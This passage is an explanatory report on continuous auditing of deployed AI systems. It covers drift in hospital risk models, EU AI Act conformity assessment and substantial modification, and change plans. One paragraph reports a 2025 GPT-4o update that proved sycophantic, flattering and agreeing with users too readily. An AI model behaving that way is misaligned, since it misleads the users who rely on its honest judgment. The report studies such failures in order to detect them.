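# Auditing Deployed AI Systems Continuously for Data Quality, Robustness and Outcomes

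## What is being checked, and when

Continuous auditing of an AI system is the automatic and repeated checking of that system against stated criteria after people have begun to use it. A system can pass every test before release and fall short a year later because its incoming data or its users have changed, or because the supplier has altered it. The checks cover the quality of the data, the robustness of the model (how well it keeps performing when inputs are unusual, degraded or hostile) and the outcomes (what happens to people because an organisation used the system). The main alternative is the conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets specified requirements, which usually takes place once, before anyone sells or uses the product. How much repeated checks add to a single assessment depends on what can go wrong after release.

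### A model that scores hospital patients

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings come from past examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, divides the life of such a model into development and operations. In development, engineers define the problem, collect and clean data, train a model on past cases with known correct answers (ground truth labels), and test it on cases they held back from training. Operations begin when they connect the model to live data. They then monitor and maintain it, often by retraining it on newer cases. A retrained model is a different function, so the old test results no longer describe it.

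Suppose that a hospital uses a model to score each patient's risk of deterioration, meaning becoming ill enough to need intensive care. The patient-record software of the American company Epic includes a real index of this kind. It runs every 15 minutes on 31 physiological measures and gives a score from 0 to 100, according to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a study in a 605-bed hospital. The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. It multiplies each measure x by a fixed weight b, adds the results to get s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₃₁x₃₁, and turns this sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). When the score passes the threshold at which someone must act, staff receive an alert.

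The same protocol treats the model as one of three parts, along with the mechanism that delivers the scores to staff and the routine that doctors and nurses follow when a score is high. These three parts, with the data feeds and settings, make up the deployed AI system. A test on held-back records covers only the model, and it measures only how well the model does on more cases from the same source. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warns that such tests almost always overstate performance in practice. Its example is another Epic product, a sepsis prediction model used at hundreds of US hospitals. Among patients at one large academic centre, that model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

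Careful hospitals test more than the model itself. *From compute to care* describes how a team first ran an early warning system silently, on live data but outside patient care, and then launched it in phases. The silent period exposed unexpected faults in the models and data pipelines, and the team made numerous updates before launch. However, such testing cannot account for changes that come after it.

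### Three failures that a release test can miss

The clearest case is a fault in the data. Lactate builds up in the blood of very ill patients, and the hospital's laboratory reports it in millimoles per litre. Suppose the model gives lactate a weight of 0.3, and a patient with a normal lactate of 1 has an estimated risk of 5%. The laboratory then switches to milligrams per decilitre, so the same blood gives a reading of 9. The sum s rises by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, the odds rise elevenfold, and the estimated risk jumps to 37%, although the patient is no more ill than before. The model would still do well in a test on last year's records. If the software discards implausible values and fills in an average, the fault is harder to notice, because scores look normal even though the model no longer receives patients' actual lactate values.

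Slower faults of this kind occur in real hospitals. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One system made 1.24 million predictions of inpatients' risk of deterioration. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, fell only from 0.82 in validation to 0.78 after the first six months of use, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71. A slope of 1 means that the estimated risks are spread as widely as they should be, while a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. The model therefore still ranked patients fairly well, but the risk estimates that triggered action had become inaccurate. The decline was much more strongly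 associated with missing inputs (standardised coefficient −0.42) than with patient demographics (−0.05). These associations come from a single organisation, but they are evidence against treating a validation result as a lasting property of a model.

Now suppose that every measurement is correct but the patients change, because a nearby maternity hospital closes and its patients arrive. Pregnancy raises the resting pulse, and a model trained on general inpatients may treat a fast pulse as a sign of illness. This is a failure of robustness. Distribution shift, or drift, is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Naveed and colleagues separate data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the answer. The pregnant patients cause both, because fast pulses become more common and are less likely to indicate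 illness.

A group can also be unusual only in how many of its members fall ill. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a preliminary model that ran silently in a hospital for about a month in 2020. Deterioration followed 10.1% of the 375 chest X-ray examinations, compared with 20.3% in the retrospective test set. At the test-set rate, a hypothetical model that flags 70% of patients who will deteriorate and 20% of those who will not would be right in 47% of its alerts. At the live rate, it would be right in only 28%, even though its ability to tell the two kinds of patient apart had not changed.

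More false alerts lead nurses to stop heeding them, which is the failure furthest from the model. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on body-worn monitors, covered 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled deterioration, and in some places switched them off. Body-worn monitors differ from risk scores, but their alerts burden nurses in much the same way. In the running example, nobody comes to the bedside even though the data are now sound and the scores are accurate.

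The same dependence on people and procedures can also help a hospital. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically called out the rapid response team, a hospital's emergency team for inpatients who get worse. The team went out more often, and fewer inpatients died. This too is an association, and other changes in care could explain it. Still, it suggests that the steps between the score and the patient's care deserve as much checking as the score.

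### Generative models inside products

A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text and produces text. It has no single task or defined patient population. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that the usual reasoning about drift therefore doesn't carry over. One cannot assume that such a model will decay as patients come to differ from its training data, since most clinical tasks lay outside those data from the start. Its behaviour varies instead because of the wording of the prompt (the instructions given with each request), out-of-date knowledge and the setting in which people use it. A hospital may also not know when a vendor has updated the model.

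Products built on AI models have further components that can change. Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe, which turns audio of medical consultations into entries in the patient's record, chains together speech recognition, a series of prompts, and language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Canvas, scored seven versions on 823 cases. The median score stayed at 83% to 84% through changes to prompts and data structures, then rose to about 95% in the version that introduced newer language models. The largest change in quality thus coincided with a change in a component that Canvas does not make, and the next such change may not be an improvement.

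Quality can also fall when the model itself has not changed. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to the product around the model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning from a session, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of answers. The API was unaffected, so tests run through it would have missed these problems. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce them at first, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop from the length cap.

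Problems with updates to the model itself can go unnoticed in the same way. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that proved sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter the user. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that the tests before release had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Their reactions in a short trial did not reliably predict what the update would do at scale.

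### Evaluation, monitoring, audit and conformity assessment

At workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025, someone asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists the question as still open. People use the words loosely, but four questions separate the activities well enough for practical purposes.

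| Activity | Who checks? | Against what? | When? | With what consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Developer, buyer or researcher | A test chosen for the purpose | At one point in time, often before release | A score that informs a decision |
| Monitoring | Usually whoever runs or supplies the system | Thresholds on selected measures | Repeatedly after release | Someone investigates, repairs or switches off |
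| Audit | An internal or external auditor | Stated criteria | At intervals; automatically and repeatedly in continuous auditing | A finding that those responsible must answer |
| Conformity assessment | Supplier or an independent body | Requirements in a law or standard | Usually before sale or use | The product may or may not go on the market |

The same measurement can be used for evaluation, monitoring, auditing and conformity assessment. One example is the share of deteriorating patients for whom a hospital's model raised an alert in time. A vendor can evaluate the model by calculating this share on old records. The hospital can monitor the model by calculating the share monthly and calling an engineer when it drops below 60%. An auditor checks whether the hospital made the calculation, whether the result met the criterion and whether anyone called the engineer. In a conformity assessment,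 the vendor submits the figure as evidence that the product meets a requirement. Under EU law, the vendor is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer". The provider of a high-risk system must also keep collecting and analysing evidence after release, which is called post-market monitoring.

Responsibility for monitoring is often shared. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides it between developers, who track drift and stability, and the organisations that adopt a product, which monitor workflow and user safety. What to do about a finding is the part of monitoring most easily left out. At Stanford Health Care, each monitoring plan must state what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what that person should do (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, 2025). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should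 Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) asks under what conditions records that a system generates anyway can support a claim about how well it works. For example, a log in which nurses acknowledged 98% of alerts would show that they pressed a button, but not that they went to the patient.

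### How far a principle is from a test

The criteria for these checks often start as responsible-AI principles, broad statements that a system should be safe, transparent or fair. A principle such as "the system should treat patients fairly" can't be tested until someone decides which groups to compare. The comparison also requires performance figures for each group. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* notes that the vendor did not report the Epic index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex, and tests the index for bias in eight hospitals.

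The next decision is which measure should be equal across groups, and reasonable choices conflict. Suppose 20% of patients in one group deteriorate and 10% in another, and in both groups the model flags 70% of patients who will deteriorate and 20% of those who won't. The groups then have equal rates of missed deteriorations and false alarms. But an alert is right 47% of the time in the first group and only 28% in the second, so nurses have good reason to take alerts about the second group less seriously. Making alerts equally reliable would mean giving up equality in at least one of the other two rates.

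A hospital could, for example, test a requirement that each quarter the share of deteriorating patients flagged at least six hours ahead differ by no more than five percentage points between women and men, given at least 200 deteriorations in each group. A larger gap would go to the safety committee within a week. Someone has to choose each of these figures, because the word "fair" does not specify them. Someone also has to choose what counts as deterioration. If it is defined as transfer to intensive care, and staff transfer one group later than another, the labels treated as correct answers will already reflect that unequal treatment.

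### NIST's map of monitoring

In a NIST report, Rao and colleagues try to organize this scattered field. They define monitoring as any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", and the post-deployment period as the time after a system goes into at least partial working operation. They wrote mainly about generative AI. Their team at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, with some help from three language models. It then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. The attendance lists give 33, 26 and 157 people respectively, or 216 in all, but the text gives the total as more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme and used them to revise the categories, while the reading list grew to 87 papers.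 The workshops were not recorded, so the quotations come from notes. The report is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it was not designed to measure how well any kind of monitoring works.

The team arrived at six categories, here with an example of each from the hospital.

| Category | NIST's question, in short | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do high scores still go to patients who deteriorate? |
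| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do laboratory results arrive on time? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do nurses understand the alerts and act on them? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Could someone tamper with the inputs? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Does the hospital keep the records that the law demands? |
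| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do such scores change nursing across the health service? |

Data quality has no row of its own. The change of units would show up under functionality, and late or missing results would show up under both functionality and operational monitoring. Robustness falls under functionality when the patients are unusual and under security when someone deliberately manipulates the inputs. Outcomes are harder to place. Ignored alerts belong under human factors, but whether fewer patients die is a broader question than how people interact with the system, and too narrow to count as a large-scale impact. The report also covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. The three principles of Keyes and colleagues fit the hospital's problems more closely. "System integrity" includes unintended effects of changes in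 the surrounding IT, such as the laboratory's new units. "Performance" covers accuracy as practice and input data change, and "impact" covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

Among NIST's categories, human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while the opposite was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may have neglected human factors. Naveed and colleagues also found uneven attention in their 136 works, where model performance and drift had received far more study, and had more mature tools, than fairness, privacy and other questions of responsible use.

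## One-off conformity assessment and what reopens it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024. It requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk, bans a small number of uses, and requires no assessment for most other systems. The assessment procedure comes from EU product law, which already covers lifts, toys and medical devices.

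A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III to the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. A provider can avoid this label by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessor, though an authority may disagree. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that an outside body must check under the safety laws listed in Annex I. A patient deterioration model that a vendor sells to hospitals would normally be high-risk for this second reason, under medical device law.

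### From the requirements to the CE mark

The vendor of such a model would start with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. They cover risk management, data governance (Article 10), technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The vendor also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products.

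Next the vendor writes the technical documentation, which must describe the system's intended purpose, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the test results, and the plan for monitoring after release. The vendor might state that the score is for adults on general wards, name the 31 measures and their units, and report how well the model did on held-back records. The wording of the intended purpose matters because assessors judge the system for that purpose and later compare changes with it.

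The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. Under Annex VI, called internal control, the provider itself checks that its quality management system meets the Act, that its technical documentation shows the system meets the requirements, and that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. The body audits the quality management system and examines the documentation. It can ask for the data sets and run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. If it refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider must retrain the model before applying again.

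The Annex VII procedure continues after the first assessment, because the notified body returns for periodic audits to check that the provider keeps to its quality management system. Under Article 44, its certificates expire after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, read the original proposal for the Act as a plan for Europe-wide AI auditing under other names, though they point out that Annex VII does use the word "audit".

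Once the system passes the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance, and keeps the declaration available to authorities for ten years. It then adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is purely digital. If a notified body took part, its identification number goes next to the mark. The mark gives the system access to the EU market, but Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that it does not protect a provider from liability for a defective product.

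A system's conformity assessment route depends on why it is classed as high-risk. The table combines the routes in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the 2026 amendments.

| System | Procedure | Does an outside body take part? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Only under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
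| Biometrics, where standards are missing or only partly applied | Annex VII | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, such as hiring and education | Annex VI | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Usually, though some laws let a maker that follows harmonised standards do without | 2 August 2028 |
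| Products in Annex I, Section B, such as vehicles, aircraft and now machinery | The product's own law, once it includes AI requirements | Depends on that law | Machinery by 2 August 2028; others vary |

A medical device that also serves a purpose in Annex III follows the medical device procedure.

### The position after the 2026 amendments

The dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. Without this amendment, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun on 2 August 2026. No provider has to complete the high-risk procedure yet, so there is no record of how well it works.

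The postponement has a lasting effect on older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, the Omnibus lets it keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A vendor that sells its deterioration model to one hospital in July 2028 could therefore sell the same version to others in 2030 with no assessment under the AI Act, although medical device law would still apply. The design condition gives the vendor a reason to put off improvements.

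Legislators moved the dates partly because technical standards were late. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard is supposed to turn such wording into something a company can test. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, has its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. From then on the standard is "harmonised", and authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirements.

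So far only one standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has reached that point. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a broader suite for all sectors. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A July list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows 18 published AI standards, though publication alone gives no presumption of conformity. It shows another 35 under development, including drafts on risk management and trustworthiness.

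EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, but not how accurate or robust a system must be. A provider of biometric systems cannot choose internal control and must go to a notified body until harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute, common specifications, cover the requirements in Section 2, which include accuracy and robustness. A provider of hiring software assesses itself in any case, and without standards it also decides what level of accuracy is appropriate.

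### The case for assessing once

An assessment before release tests a fixed version of the model with known settings and data, so the assessor and the vendor know what they are discussing and a second assessor can repeat the tests. Once the model is in use on a hospital ward, the patients, the staff and the surrounding software all change together, so a fall in accuracy has many possible causes.

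Assessors can also choose their cases. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 deteriorations a year, 2% of them in women who have recently given birth. It would need ten years to collect 200 such cases, the minimum in the fairness criterion suggested earlier. Before release, a vendor could gather them from the archives of many hospitals, where the outcome of each case is already recorded.

The most important advantage of a one-off assessment is that it can stop a release. The vendor has to show that the model is good enough before any patient depends on it. After release, the hospital has trained its staff and built its routines around the alerts, so switching the model off would be disruptive. Monitoring can find some harms only after patients have suffered them. A signed yes-or-no decision is also useful to a hospital that cannot test every product it buys.

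A first assessment is useful even to someone who trusts only monitoring, because without a stated purpose and a measured level of performance, nobody could tell whether a system had changed for the worse. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, also treats the first assessment as the reference point for judging later changes.

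How far this argument applies to the AI Act depends on who does the assessment. Under internal control, the company that wants to release the system also decides whether it may, and an authority can intervene only from outside the procedure. The result of an assessment is also no clearer than the criteria it uses. In 2021, Mökander and colleagues asked for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts, and for stronger safeguards around internal checks. Only one harmonised standard is in force, so the request for verifiable criteria is still largely unmet. The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure to the other areas of Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

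### Procedures made for lifts and toys

Even an outside assessor may follow the wrong procedure. Jacobs and colleagues work at Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of organisations that assess products. They therefore know the system well and have some professional stake in outside assessment. They mapped the procedures in every product law of Annex I, Section A, and found that they vary widely but are mostly built from a standard set of modules lettered A to H. In one common combination, B with C, an outside body examines a specimen of the design, and the manufacturer then makes sure each copy matches it.

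One-off assessment suits a toy because, if the design is sound, the main remaining danger is a badly made copy. Copies of a program are identical, so the danger comes from new kinds of input, new uses and updates. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection of an opaque or continuously learning model is inconclusive, so an assessor should also examine how the company deals with unexpected behaviour, and that only surveillance over time can show whether the company follows its own procedures. Annex VII largely provides for both this examination and the surveillance, but Modules B, C, F and G do not require anyone to audit the quality management system.

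None of the four hospital AI systems that Kopanitsa followed was learning during the study, yet their risk estimates became less accurate. Models therefore need surveillance whether or not they continue to learn.

Legislators have since addressed much of the criticism. When Jacobs and colleagues wrote, the Omnibus was still a proposal that would have added an assessment of the quality management system for products but removed the existing checks of their technical documentation. Where a product law relies on module H, which covers only quality assurance, nobody would then have had to test the AI system itself. The final Omnibus keeps the documentation checks and adds both assessment and surveillance of the quality management system. On paper, AI in medical devices, lifts and toys now gets the combination that the critics wanted.

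Under internal control, which is unchanged, a provider of software for hiring or for grading exams checks its own quality management system and monitoring arrangements once, and no notified body reviews them later. The rule for classifying products as high-risk is also essentially unchanged. A product counts only if the law covering it requires outside assessment, and legislators mostly decided which products need that assessment without AI in mind. The worst gap that Jacobs and colleagues found concerns custom-made medical devices. Software made to guide one patient's treatment, where a wrong decision could be fatal, belongs to the highest risk class in medical device law. But unless the device is an implant, it needs no outside assessment, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to it either.

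### What the provider owes after release

The Act supplements the first assessment with continued monitoring. Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the requirements in Section 2. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can examine it before release.

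Article 72 sets no measures, intervals or thresholds for monitoring. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance that includes a voluntary template. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start. The stated reason for the change is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, two vendors of similar models may measure different things, leaving a hospital unable to compare their results.

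Providers also depend on what deployers send them. In the lactate example, the hospital's laboratory changed its units, and the vendor would find out only if it received the readings or someone complained. The requirements in Section 2 also cover only the system and how people can oversee it, so a model could meet all of them while nurses ignored its alerts. A separate duty to report serious incidents (Article 73) covers some of the harm to people.

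For products, and for biometric systems under Annex VII, a notified body can check during its surveillance whether the provider actually does the monitoring. For systems under internal control, market surveillance authorities are responsible for this check.

### When a change makes a new system

Under Article 43 of the Act, an AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider makes the change only for a customer who already uses the system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements in Section 2 or modifies the intended purpose for which it was assessed.

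The European Commission's *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, treats the modified system as a new one. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, while the definition requires that compliance is affected. The difference matters because a provider often cannot know whether an update affects compliance until it has done much of the testing that a new assessment would involve.

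Under both texts, the assessment reopens only if the system changes. Nobody changed the model when the laboratory switched units or the maternity hospital closed, so the resulting drift does not trigger a reassessment, however much it harms performance. The declaration of conformity still stands, and patients are protected by the monitoring under Article 72 and the provider's duty to correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies. Retraining the model on pregnant patients would change the system, so fixing the problem may trigger a reassessment even though the drift did not. The vendor must check whether it had planned for that change.

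CERRE traces the concept of substantial modification to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules. As a rule of thumb, a modification is substantial if the product needs new safeguards because it has become more dangerous, is dangerous in a new way, or no longer matches what the first risk assessment covered. The guide does not require a new assessment to repeat tests of aspects that the change leaves untouched, and it treats software updates as maintenance as long as they do not affect compliance.

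Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. A hospital that rebuilt a vendor's model could become the provider this way. The Omnibus lists what the original provider must then give the new one, including technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes reopen the assessment. CERRE's paper suggests sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the system around it, the safeguards or the human oversight arrangements. It counts revised system prompts as changes to the system, which is sensible given the Claude Code complaints, where a line added to the prompt had measurably lowered quality. The paper also proposes lists of changes that do and do not reopen the assessment, modelled on EU guidance for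 medical software.

### Changes planned in advance

Providers can avoid a new assessment by describing a change before they make it. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes. For other systems, the definition of substantial modification has a similar effect, since it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan.

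For example, the vendor of the deterioration model could declare that it will retrain the model every quarter on the same 31 measures. It would release a new version only if the AUROC on recent cases is at least 0.80, the calibration slope is between 0.9 and 1.1, and the shares of deteriorating women and men that the model flags differ by no more than five percentage points. Adding doctors' written notes as an input would fall outside this plan, and the vendor would have to consider a new assessment. The assessor therefore approves both the first version and the rule for judging later ones.

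The United States has a more developed form of this idea. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends three parts: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application if it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

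The US and EU differ mainly in who reviews the plan. In the United States, a public agency reviews it before release. In the EU, a notified body would review it for most medical software, but the provider of a hiring tool under internal control approves its own plan. American plans can also cover updates that engineers make by hand, whereas the explicit EU exemption applies only to systems that continue to learn. A European vendor that retrains its model by hand each quarter has to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition. CERRE considers this wording likely to cover an update that follows a plan declared in advance.

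### A hiring tool and four variations

CERRE tests the concept of substantial modification on realistic hypothetical cases. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in easy updates, though Schnurr is solely responsible for its conclusions. In one case, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs that has passed its conformity assessment. Its personnel department then uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Unless the first assessment anticipated these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, because both the purpose and the risks have changed. The retailer would then become the provider and assess its own changes, because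 employment systems are assessed through internal control.

In one of the four harder variations, the retailer adds no data or functions but extends the ranking of applicants to every job it advertises. The purpose stays within employment, and the Act does not settle how much a system's purpose can widen within one listed use, but the wording of the definition suggests an answer. If the vendor had the system assessed for entry-level shop jobs, ranking accountants is a different purpose. If the vendor had instead written "all jobs in retail companies", ranking accountants would be within the assessed purpose, but the vendor would have had to show that the system works for accountants.

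In another variation, the department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Though it looks like maintenance, retraining that alters accuracy across groups is one of CERRE's examples elsewhere of a change that can affect compliance. Suppose the assessed version shortlisted 60% of suitable women and 62% of suitable men, and the retrained version shortlists 54% and 64%. Whether this ten-point gap reopens the assessment depends on whether the provider planned the retraining and set a limit on such gaps.

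The retailer may also use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The model's code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. Since the vendor built the settings page, it could have tested the full range of settings the page allows. If it tested only the default settings, the fact that customers can change them is weak evidence that anyone foresaw the results.

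In the last of the four variations, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer one, and accuracy changes markedly. This change is the most likely of the four to count as substantial, unless the first assessment provided for it. The definition includes changes for the better, and this may well be one, as it was when Hyperscribe received newer language models. A better average can also hide a group for whom results declined. CERRE notes that first trying the new model on randomly chosen applicants might count either as research or as use of the modified system, but the Act's exemption for research before release excludes testing in real-world conditions.

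All four answers depend on what the vendor wrote at the start. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment means more work for the vendor before release but fewer reassessments for everyone later. The risk is that a vendor may claim a broad scope but test only a narrow part of it. An assessor can reduce this risk by asking for results on each job type, setting and kind of update the vendor wants to cover.

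Small changes can also add up. If the retailer accepts any update that lowers the share of suitable women on the shortlist by less than two percentage points, five updates that each lower it by 1.5 points would all pass, for a total loss of 7.5 points. CERRE recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification, but suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of them amounts to a substantial modification. These checks would add to the compliance burden. A company can get much of the benefit by comparing each new version with the one first assessed as well as with the one it replaces.

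### Four hospital systems in a chain

The hospital case in the same paper shows a limit of any plan that covers only one product. A hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery. System B uses that estimate when suggesting anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. To reduce false alarms for nurses, it uses tighter alert thresholds for patients whom A rates as high-risk and looser ones for the rest. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly using C's estimates.

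The vendor of System A now recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change plan declared in advance covers the update, so the update alone is probably not a substantial modification. But CERRE points out that B and C may now receive ratings that differ from the ones their vendors used to validate them.

Suppose, for illustration, that System C raises an alert at a score of 50 for high-risk patients, meaning those whose risk A estimates at 10% or more, and at 70 for everyone else. Before the update, A estimates an 80-year-old woman's risk at 12%. Afterwards it estimates 8%, which is more accurate. When her score from C reaches 60 on the ward, C doesn't raise the alert that would have brought a nurse to her bed under the old estimate. A has improved and C is unchanged, but C's vendor had tested its thresholds when patients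 like her were in the high-risk group.

No single vendor has made a substantial modification, and the Act does not make clear who should reassess the combination. According to a summary on Mondaq, draft Commission guidelines call for assessing linked systems as a whole when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. But this guidance concerns whether a combination is high-risk, and all four systems here already are. Article 72 is more useful because it requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. C's vendor can't do this without knowing that A is about to change, and CERRE finds that the Act has little on how companies should notify each other of modifications. The hospital is the only party sure to know how all four systems connect. It could use its contracts to ask for notice of updates, and rerun C's tests on A's new ratings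 before the update goes live.

### A general-purpose assistant with no baseline

A chat assistant built on a large language model usually has no first conformity assessment to compare changes against, because its maker does not sell it for a high-risk purpose. The law is still fairly clear if a company uses the assistant to build a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even though it has not changed the model, and it must carry out its own conformity assessment.

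Most use is less deliberate. In another example from CERRE, a company gives all its employees access to the assistant. Recruiters still rank applicants themselves, but they ask it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience systematically. At a university, lecturers use it to write exam questions and model answers, then grade students' work by hand against those answers. The assistant influences who gets a job or a good mark, although nobody decided to deploy it for that purpose. A strict reading would make many employers and universities providers of high-risk systems, while a lenient one would leave some consequential uses without any assessment.

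Agents, which plan and carry out tasks with other software, make the problem worse. An agent with access to a company's files and email might compare job applicants as one step in a larger task from a manager. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such cases, because the rule depends on identifying a person or company that gave the system its new purpose, and here the purpose arises from what the agent does.

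## Data quality before and after release

The intended purpose that a provider writes down for its system also sets the standard for the system's data, because data quality means fitness for a stated use. The same patient records can be good enough for one model and useless for another. Part 1 of the international standard ISO/IEC 5259, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), gives a similar definition, under which data have quality if they meet the organisation's requirements "for a specified context". This definition is weak because the organisation sets its own requirements, so a vendor can easily meet them by setting them low.

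### The parts of data quality

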